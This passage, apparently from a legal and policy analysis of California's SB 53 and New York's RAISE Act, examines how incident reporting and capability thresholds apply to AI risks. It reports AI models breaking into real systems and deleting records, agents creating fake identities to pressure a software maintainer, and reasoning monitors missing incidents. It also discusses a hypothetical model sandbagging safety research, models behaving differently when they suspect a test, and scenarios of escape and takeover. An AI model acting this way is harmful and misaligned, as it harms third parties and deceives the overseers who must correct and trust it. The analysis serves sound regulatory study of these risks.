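So there was at least a reasonable case for requiring a report. Snow testified before the findings about the logs came out, and neither he nor Bauer-Kahan mentioned deception when they discussed the thresholds. The committee's background paper also omits deception and describes reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

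### Claude models in misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found similar events. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records.

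Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence to justify continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but when researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, evade oversight or pursue any goal beyond the exercise.

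Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and no human intervened in the transcripts Anthropic analyzed. The conduct therefore looks like a cyberattack with no meaningful human supervision, which both laws list, but it lacks the required amount of harm. It is doubtful that the models evaded control, because the internet connection was already open, and Anthropic's Kyla Guru testified that Claude "did not break out of a sandbox".

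The deception category probably doesn't apply either, though a later Anthropic experiment complicates this. It found that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If Mythos 5 had written this to mislead a monitor, the state would have a good argument for deception. But a model that has reasoned its way to a convenient belief isn't obviously deceiving anyone, and Anthropic found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

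These incidents also show how much a company's account can change after a 15-day deadline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, treated the events as closer to operational failures. By September, the company had decided that its claims about what Claude believed were too strong. Under both laws, a developer that learns more after filing a report "may" amend it but doesn't have to. Anthropic missed the fourth incident, from January, in its first search and found it only in August. If that incident had been reportable, California's deadline would have run from August, so the seven-month delay would not have broken the rule.

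### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), the agents created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos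 5 attempted the attack.

AISI had no duty to report under either US law because it isn't a frontier developer. Any duty would have fallen on Anthropic, since a developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models" even when someone else is using them. The published accounts describe no injury or large loss, so the incident could only be reportable under the deception category. But it doesn't fit that category, which covers deception "against the frontier developer", because the model used the fake identities to deceive a volunteer who maintained some software.

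The control-evasion clause covers a model that evades the control of either its developer or its user, but deception is reportable only when the model deceives its developer, which is a strange gap. If a model running a bank's payments hid its activities from the bank, the developer would not have to report it as deception, however dangerous it was.

### Covert poor work on safety research

Subtler deception is harder to classify. Suppose a developer uses its own model to help with safety research, and staff notice that the model sometimes does the work badly on purpose and makes up excuses. The developer then gives the model matched sets of tasks, and it does worse on those described as safety research.

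This hypothetical case arguably fits the deception category better than the real ones involving Claude, even though nobody is hurt. The model misled its own developer, and staff first saw it do so during ordinary work. The exemption would probably cover the results from the matched tasks, because those were an evaluation designed to bring out the behavior, but it wouldn't cover what staff had seen earlier.

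It is harder to show that the model was trying "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer, because doing bad research on a future monitoring system is different from disabling the current one. The state could argue that a company builds its controls through safety research, so a model weakens those controls when it secretly does the research badly. The developer could answer that the model was only avoiding work it objected to.

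The link to catastrophic risk is also indirect. Bad research could slow safety work if staff relied on it, but it would be hard to estimate how much this raised the chance of an incident with more than 50 casualties. A cautious lawyer might advise the developer to file a report, though it is doubtful that the developer has a duty to do so.

The state could still learn this from a large developer's regular summaries on internal use if the developer assessed the poor work as a way of getting around oversight.

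### When models suspect a test

The exemption for evaluations is justified because developers deliberately put models in situations designed to elicit lies. Without it, a company that tested thoroughly could have to file thousands of reports with the state. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for testing whether models sabotage safety research. The exemption would apply if a developer used such a test and its model sabotaged the work.

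The exemption depends on what the evaluation was designed for, so the model's beliefs don't matter. If a model doing real work deceives its developer because it thinks it is in a test, it isn't exempt. The developer would probably argue that the deception showed little real risk, since the model thought nothing was at stake, but the Mythos 5 reruns are a reason to distrust that argument.

Conversely, a model that behaves well when it suspects a test makes test results like Anthropic's hard to interpret. In a simulated version of its worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In every such case, the newer models first correctly stated that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was cautious about how far this predicts their real-world behavior.

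If models behave badly mainly during real work, the exemption deprives the state of little information, because the most important deception happens outside tests and is reportable. But developers are least likely to catch that deception, and they can't report it if they don't notice it. The monitors that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident would have missed it.

Some cases in between are hard to classify. A training run isn't an evaluation in the ordinary sense, so deception during training should be reportable if it shows enough risk. A test for one kind of misbehavior can also reveal another, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. Developers have an incentive to describe their evaluations broadly, as tests of "misaligned behavior in general", so that anything a model does falls within the exemption. Requiring them to record each evaluation's purpose before running it would make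 this harder.

### What California has received

The public doesn't know whether any developer has filed a critical safety incident report. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal where developers can confidentially submit incident reports and summaries on internal use. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had come in through the portal. He replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information and that OpenAI's incident had not met the threshold, but he did not say whether it had received any reports.

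Snow acknowledged that the state knew about the summer's incidents through voluntary public disclosure, not because of a legal duty to report. His office had since briefed developers on their obligations under SB 53 and was writing procedures for handling reports. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If no incident has met the definition, developers could be complying fully without having filed any reports, so the number of filings won't show whether they are.

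Journalists can't get incident reports through a records request, because California exempts them from its public records law. CalMatters noted in December 2025 that the state can share the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions. New York has a similar exemption. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, which might reveal more details.

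The first official information on critical safety incidents should come in a report to California's legislature, which the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists as due on 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The report will contain only anonymized and aggregated information about incidents the office has reviewed. There are so few frontier developers that even "one incident involving an AI-hosting platform" would identify the company, so the office may have to be vague. New York's reporting duty begins in January 2027, so it didn't apply to any of the incidents of 2026, and the state's first report isn't due until 2028.

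California also has to decide what to do with the reports it gets. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies how to triage incident information as one of the choices that will shape the law for years. It also concludes that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Harm and near misses

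Other definitions of an AI incident would have classified the events of summer 2026 differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several of these definitions and finds that they disagree on whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident.

| Definition | What counts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, a public archive | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system | Included |
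| OECD, an intergovernmental organization | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Not included |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Not included |
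| SB 53 and RAISE, "critical safety incident" | The four kinds of event described above | Only some deception of the developer |

Unlike the EU's rules, the two state laws can require a report of deception before anyone is harmed. But the EU's definition of a reportable incident has no billion-dollar threshold for property damage, and it includes serious disruption of critical infrastructure even if nobody is hurt. The EU also sets shorter deadlines for some harms. Reports are due within two days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other harms.

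The OECD's definition doesn't include near misses either, but its threshold for harm is so low that this matters less. An entry in its automated incident monitor, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), classes the Claude break-ins as an AI incident, though California law did not require them to be reported.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk fields routinely collect reports of near misses, and that no widely used system does so for AI. Airlines report near-collisions because they often have the same causes as crashes and there are many more of them to learn from. The Hugging Face break-in was a near miss in this sense, because the same abilities might have done far more damage if aimed at a power company instead of a set of test answers.

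Anthropic's experience suggests that whether a reporting rule would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, the usual objection, depends on how the rule is written. The company's wider search covered 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review. A rule requiring developers to report every suspicious transcript would be useless. But the search ended with the same four incidents the company already knew about and found nothing else as serious. A rule limited to incidents that serious would have produced only four reports, which regulators could have handled.

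A sensible addition would require developers to report any time their model gains unauthorized access to an outsider's system without a person directing the attack, whatever the damage. This would have covered the Hugging Face break-in and all four of Anthropic's incidents, but it would still miss a model that secretly did poor safety research. Companies may not strongly oppose such a change. In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), although it had earlier opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

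## How developers turn the definition into capability thresholds

Incident reports reach the state after something has gone wrong. Before a release, the definition of catastrophic risk affects developers mainly through the frontier AI framework, in which each large developer has to decide what level of model capability corresponds to the amount of harm in the definition.

### From a harm to a test

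The legislature fixed the harm and the listed conduct, and left the rest to the company. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must describe how it:

1. defines thresholds for spotting models with "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and tests models against them
2. applies safeguards based on the results
3. reviews the results and the safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company

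It must then publish the framework and comply with it. New York's amended law follows the same scheme.

The laws define the catastrophic harm that developers must plan for, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, but let each developer decide what level of model capability signals that risk.

It is hard to derive a capability threshold from the statutory definition. Suppose a company worries that its model could shut down a power grid on its own. To set a threshold, it would have to estimate how capable a model must be before a billion-dollar attack becomes a foreseeable and material risk. That depends on how many people would try, how well the grid's owners defend it, and how quickly someone would notice, none of which benchmark scores measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly criticizes capability thresholds in general because they are used as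 proxies for risk but don't specify how likely or severe the harm is.

Outsiders may not see the whole threshold, because a company can redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Those grounds could easily cover the exact test score that triggers a safeguard. The company must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

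### What the companies have written

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyber offense, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control, and sorts models into capability tiers. Anthropic also has a voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In a footnote to the July 2026 version, Anthropic expressly declines to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk. It uses the term there for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

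Anthropic therefore uses "catastrophic risk" to cover an incident with 51 serious injuries in one document and to mean human extinction in another. If it reports under its voluntary policy that catastrophic risk is low, readers can't infer that the risk of an attack killing 60 people is also low.

OpenAI also has two frameworks, and it names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law. That document covers risks of "severe harm", including more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. It leaves out serious injuries, so an incident with 12 deaths and 60 serious injuries would meet the statutory threshold but fall below the figures OpenAI gives. The omission probably has no legal effect, because the word "including" leaves the list open and OpenAI states elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as California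 defines them. It would matter if the company's risk modelers used only the listed figures.

In other respects the document is broader than the statute, partly because it also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers manipulation of public opinion, which the statute does not list, and models that help people carry out cyberattacks, which the statute covers only when the model acts without meaningful human supervision. It covers nuclear and radiological weapons less fully, since its higher CBRN tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

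The April 2025 version of OpenAI's older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Google DeepMind's thresholds don't use a number. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the company's cyber threshold, which refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". In September 2025, Google DeepMind used similar language when it added harmful manipulation to its framework, and it extended its approach to misaligned models that might stop operators from directing or shutting them down (Google DeepMind, 2025).

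In its 2025 framework, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, in cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and worked back to the abilities that would make them possible. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts Meta and xAI among the nine companies whose policies had capability thresholds at the end of 2025, and notes that xAI relied on benchmark scores much more than most. Both companies have since published fuller versions of their policies.

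| Document | Harm it is meant to prevent | Areas tracked | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Catastrophic risk under the statute | Cyber offense, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control | None in the company's summary |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Existential threats, global destabilization and similar | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems, automated research | Yes |
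| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "Severe harm", including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Cyber offense, CBRN, manipulation, loss of control | Treated as part of loss of control |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Harm "at severe scale" | CBRN, cybersecurity, manipulation, misalignment, automated research | Yes |
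| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Catastrophic outcomes, with no number | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | None |

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually specific. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company will also treat the threshold as crossed if two years' worth of AI progress happens in one year and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled pace.

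Whether automated research is a catastrophic risk under the statute is a separate question, but the clearest thresholds for it are in voluntary documents.

The companies also compare their models with different baselines. For its second CBRN tier, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools, which predate capable chatbots. This fits the statute well, because the exclusion for public information does not count foundation models as public sources. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives, as an example baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Help that those models could already give might therefore not count toward the threshold, although it would count under the statute.

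OpenAI's two documents suggest that the statutory figures have had little influence on its capability thresholds. The financial harm in the Preparedness Framework is hundreds of times larger than that in SB 53. Yet the top cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold word for word, and the middle tier closely follows its "High" threshold. If OpenAI first chose those thresholds with hundreds of billions of dollars in mind, they could be too high to catch a model that would do $2 billion of damage. OpenAI could reply that the two amounts of damage don't require very different abilities, because a model that can break into one well-defended power company can probably break into fifty.

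### One threshold followed to its safeguards

Cybersecurity is the easiest area to follow all the way through, because OpenAI had to apply its top threshold in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI has a capability threshold that closely matches the statute's clause on unsupervised cyberattacks, though the threshold's wording predates the law. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or plan and execute a new kind of attack from a general goal.

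Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI runs evaluations as proxies for each tier, with scores chosen in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached the tier, but a high score only prompts more work, such as attacks by human experts and outside testing. The final decision is a "holistic judgment". The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) had criticized OpenAI's High and Critical levels for having no clear link to particular tests or numerical scores.

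On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. Treating "cannot rule out" as enough is sensible, because proof would come only after the model had broken into an important system.

OpenAI quickly paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, and began monitoring its reasoning in all agentic uses, including training. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had classified at that level.

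OpenAI seems to have worked out at least some of this late. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, pointed out that the company had set a Critical threshold without saying how it would respond if a model reached it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a new version was coming and that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's early results as signs of growing risk.

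OpenAI states in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates the probability and severity of cyber harm, but the framework doesn't include any of these estimates. People outside the company therefore can't check whether the Critical capability threshold is the level at which a cyberattack causing $1 billion in damage becomes a material risk.

OpenAI announced the pause in its internal use of Astra under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Its statutory framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, doesn't clearly require one. The tiers in that framework list abilities and examples but attach no particular safeguard to any of them. OpenAI generally promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which it doesn't define. If it had kept using Astra internally, the attorney general would have struggled to show that it had violated the framework.

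### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues want to make thresholds comparable by converting them into expected harm. For each way of misusing a model, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average harm from a success. They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds.

As a hypothetical example, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at one kind of attack, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. A model that doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate raises the expected harm to $80 million, adding $60 million. The method then adjusts this added harm for how the company releases the model. If only vetted customers could use it, the added harm might be a fifth as large, or $12 million. If anyone could download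 the weights and strip out the safeguards, it might be three times as large, or $180 million.

An attacker has to get through several stages, so the success rate is itself the product of the chances of success at each stage. With three stages and a 50% chance at each, an attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 70%, the success rate rises to about 34%, so modest help at every stage nearly triples the number of successful attacks.

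The method shows that OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would result. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the same model could cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. They also report that Anthropic has no cyber threshold. That is true of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the category in February 2026, but they don't consider the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offense.

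Their numbers are much less well supported than their method. They base the cyber model on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. They describe their success rates, attack volumes and release adjustments as illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

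They treat automated AI research differently because it has no single path to harm. It could speed up every other danger, so nobody can estimate its risk by multiplying attempts by success rates. They propose measuring the normal trend in AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks it. The existing language of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already fits this threshold, unlike Critical cyber ability, which has no equivalent at the other two companies.

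Expected annual harm fits SB 53 and RAISE poorly because both laws set their thresholds for a single incident, as the paper partly acknowledges. The $60 million in the example is the total from 300 extra attacks, each far below the statutory threshold. To fit the laws, a company would have to calculate the chance of one very large incident separately, which is harder because data on such incidents are scarce.

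### How much the frameworks commit a company to do

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. It adapts the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and groups them under identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the process.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, triple the median, using only promises that competitors have already made. That figure is more telling than the low scores, because companies can't excuse falling short of it by saying that the standard comes from industries with decades more experience.

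| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The highest score any company achieved was lowest in analysis and evaluation, the area that includes turning a harm into a threshold. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable definition. A risk tolerance has to specify both severity and probability. SB 53 could have helped with severity, for which it supplies a number, but it supplies none for probability.

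Stelling and colleagues also found that companies reserve discretion at important points with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses similar language. For example, the company says it "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company approaches using third parties, and describing an optional practice probably satisfies that requirement.

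The scores measure only whether a document contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. They are also a year old and describe frameworks from before SB 53 took effect. The law seems to have improved the documents somewhat. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) reported that five leading companies, including Meta and xAI, had published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached. It still found "weak teeth", as some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority.

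### Flexibility and checking

Supporters of letting developers set the thresholds argue that nobody in government knows where the thresholds should be. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they develop best practices. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, likewise sees the law as a way to gather information while the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behavior (*California's AI law works by staying narrow*).

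That premise is hard to dispute, since even the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical reading of a federal proposal, concludes that no agreed methods exist for evaluating cyber or CBRN capability, loss of control or self-improvement. If a legislature had written its own capability levels in 2025, it would probably have set them badly.

Companies have also revised their thresholds much faster than a legislature could. Anthropic lists four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and May 2026, and a fifth took effect in July. The May version changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

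But a company can also use the same freedom to weaken its policy. Anthropic's previous policy committed it to reduce its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version dropped this commitment. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused alone, careless ones might just set the pace of development. The new version also dropped the unfinished cyber category, five months before AI models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's reasons may be good, but neither law gives regulators a say in whether they are.

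California lawmakers gave this flexibility to companies rather than to the state. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered. Lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature, according to the California Assembly committee. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies start a formal process for setting standards and hold companies to the result.

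Critics have a stronger case about verification than about standards. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own practices and government bodies verify their claims. SB 53 is weaker on the verification part. It gives no agency a specific power to rerun a company's tests, and lawmakers removed the requirement for independent audits.

The argument for flexibility doesn't justify that removal. An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised and applied the safeguards needed given its own results, without the state choosing a single threshold. Anthropic already plans a similar outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its voluntary policy. In the same document, it writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.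 In November 2026, OpenAI went further in one respect, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These steps are useful, but SB 53 doesn't require them, and a company with something to hide is the least likely to take them voluntarily.

### Whether a voluntary promise binds

Suppose OpenAI promises to monitor its models for political manipulation and then stops. Manipulation isn't listed conduct, so the risk normally falls outside the statutory definition. But the promise is in the document OpenAI has named as its frontier AI framework, and SB 53 penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

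The state would read those words literally and add that courts must construe the law liberally. OpenAI would point to the statutory definition of a frontier AI framework, which covers protocols for managing catastrophic risks. On that reading, the pages about manipulation are in the same document as the framework but aren't part of it. OpenAI's argument seems better, because under the state's reading a company would increase its legal exposure by writing about extra risks in the same document, and other companies would then leave them out.

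If Anthropic broke a promise about biological weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the statute would clearly cover the risk, but the policy is voluntary. The state could argue that the statute defines a framework by its content, so a document full of protocols for catastrophic risks counts as a framework whatever the company calls it. Anthropic would reply that the law requires "a" framework, that it has published one, and that it never meant the policy to be that framework.

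The same argument might be easier to make against OpenAI. Its Frontier Governance Framework states that it and the Preparedness Framework together describe OpenAI's practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI decides to deploy models. A court could treat at least that appendix as part of the statutory document.

A promise made in a voluntary document is very unlikely to be enforceable under SB 53 if it concerns a risk outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's commitment to log all its critical development work once models can automate AI research would be one such promise if automated AI research turns out to fall outside the definition.

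The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk fills part of the gap, because it applies wherever a company makes them, including in a voluntary policy or a blog post. If Anthropic claimed to have safeguards against biological misuse that it knew it didn't have, the ban would apply whatever the document was called. The ban doesn't cover a promise that a company makes sincerely and later abandons, because the promise wasn't false when the company made it. It also doesn't cover statements about political manipulation, since these aren't normally about catastrophic risk. Ordinary consumer protection law might still apply to both, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place.

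When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that the law ensures that companies can't abandon these commitments "quietly". This is accurate in that a company must publish and justify a change to its statutory framework, but it has 30 days to do so. It could arguably change a threshold on the first of the month, release a model on the second, and explain the change on the thirtieth.

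This gives companies a reason to put their most ambitious promises in a voluntary document and keep the one required by law general. Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated the two, although neither has cited this incentive. Anthropic says it wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on the risks it considers most important.

### Alleged breaches

Disputes over whether developers have kept to their safety frameworks predate SB 53. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* alleged that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, the next level of safeguards in its policy at the time, when it released Claude 4 Opus. The article later added that Anthropic had disclosed the relevant changes in a marked-up copy of the policy, though the policy's version history didn't highlight them. Under SB 53, a developer would have to publish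 a justification for a similar change to its statutory framework if the change was material.

In an early allegation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when a model combined strong cyber ability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

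The wording had already confused at least one specialist. The 2025 commentary on the Preparedness Framework listed misalignment safeguards, qualified with "probably", among the requirements that High cyber ability would trigger for large-scale internal use. If a specialist can't be sure what the document requires, the attorney general will find it difficult to prove a violation. Two months before the allegation, Stelling and colleagues had warned that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

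It is also unclear whether an ambiguity in the framework should favor the state or the company. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the state, but they also tend to read penalty provisions narrowly, which would favor the company. The good-faith exception wouldn't necessarily help OpenAI, because it applies to false statements, not to a failure to follow the framework. A company that honestly misread its own rules could still owe a penalty, though the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

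The attorney general's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in could raise the same problem. OpenAI states in the Frontier Governance Framework that it runs models in a sandbox and restricts their outgoing connections by default, but this doesn't promise that the sandbox will hold. If that commitment applied in July 2026, the state could ask how the models reached the internet. OpenAI would answer that it did use a sandbox and that the models found a flaw nobody knew about.

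## Risks of more capable systems that the definition reaches or misses

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act mentions AGI, so they cover the dangers that people associate with much more capable models only if those dangers meet the same criteria that apply to an attack on a power company.

### Why a takeover counts

Suppose a model copies itself out of its developer's data center, hides for a year, and then releases a pathogen that kills most of the people on Earth. This meets the definition because a single release kills more than 50 people and the model has evaded its developer's control. Because the definition is about risk, a developer that can foresee this has to address it in its framework before the model escapes.

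A takeover that kills nobody would probably still meet the definition, because it would include a smaller harm that does. A model that seized power would need computers to run on, and the largest AI data centers cost many billions of dollars each. If the model took over a $10 billion data center and the owner could no longer use it, the owner would arguably have lost property, and the model would have evaded control.

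The argument fails if people give up control willingly, because "evading" implies that someone was trying to keep control. If a government hands control of its army to a model by an ordinary vote, the model has not evaded anyone's control unless it later refuses to give the army back.

A company could also deny that a takeover is a material risk. In one paper, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, but said the consequences could be "catastrophic or even existential". If "material" refers to probability alone, a remote risk doesn't count. But some companies would find this awkward to argue. In a separate analysis from September 2025, the committee notes that heads of major AI companies signed a public statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.

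A takeover might well begin inside the company, with a model that no customer has used. Both laws cover this, because the definition includes risks from a model's development and use as well as its deployment, and a large developer's framework must address models that get around oversight. Bommasani and colleagues had already warned that sufficiently capable systems may learn to deceive people to reach their objectives, and concluded that internal testing needs oversight as much as released products do.

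The public won't see much of the assessments of internal use. Before SB 53 passed, lawmakers removed them from its public disclosure requirements, one of the changes that answered opponents' objections. The state gets confidential summaries instead. These are the documents most likely to contain early signs of a takeover, and because they are confidential, the state will have to judge them without help from outside researchers.

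The coverage of models in training also has a small gap. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model partway through its first training run may not qualify yet. If a run uses 10^27 operations at a steady rate over 100 days, the model reaches the threshold at the end of the tenth day, and an escape on the ninth falls outside the definition. This hardly matters while a model is much weaker on the ninth day than on the hundredth, but it would matter if training became so efficient that a model could be dangerous before reaching 10^26 operations.

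### Harder scenarios

The takeover case involves a single dangerous event and a model that disobeys someone. Many researchers worry about futures that lack one or both of these features.

| Scenario | Harm threshold | Single incident | Listed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that automates AI research | Met only through a later model | Only through a later model | Not by the research itself |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps never met | No | No |
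| A small group seizing power | Depends on how violent it is | Usually | Often not, because people direct the model |
| Mass persuasion | Rarely met | Rarely | Usually not |
| Mass unemployment | Not met by lost wages | No | No |
| Many interacting agents | Can be met | Possibly | Only if an agent attacks, commits a listed crime or evades control |

### AI that automates AI research

AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. In *AI is now building its own successor*, Barrett (2026) reported two disclosures by leading labs in one week of September that this practice was growing. Ziosi and colleagues call the point at which AI fully automates AI research "recursive self-improvement". They warn that it could cause an "intelligence explosion", a very fast rise in what AI can do.

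In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) reduce the question to one number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Suppose r is 2. When total research doubles, the software becomes four times as efficient, so the AI researchers running on it work four times as fast. The next doubling of research takes twice as much work but half the time, and the one after that takes half the time again. If r is one half, each doubling takes about 40% longer than the last. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson argue from past data that r could be above 1.

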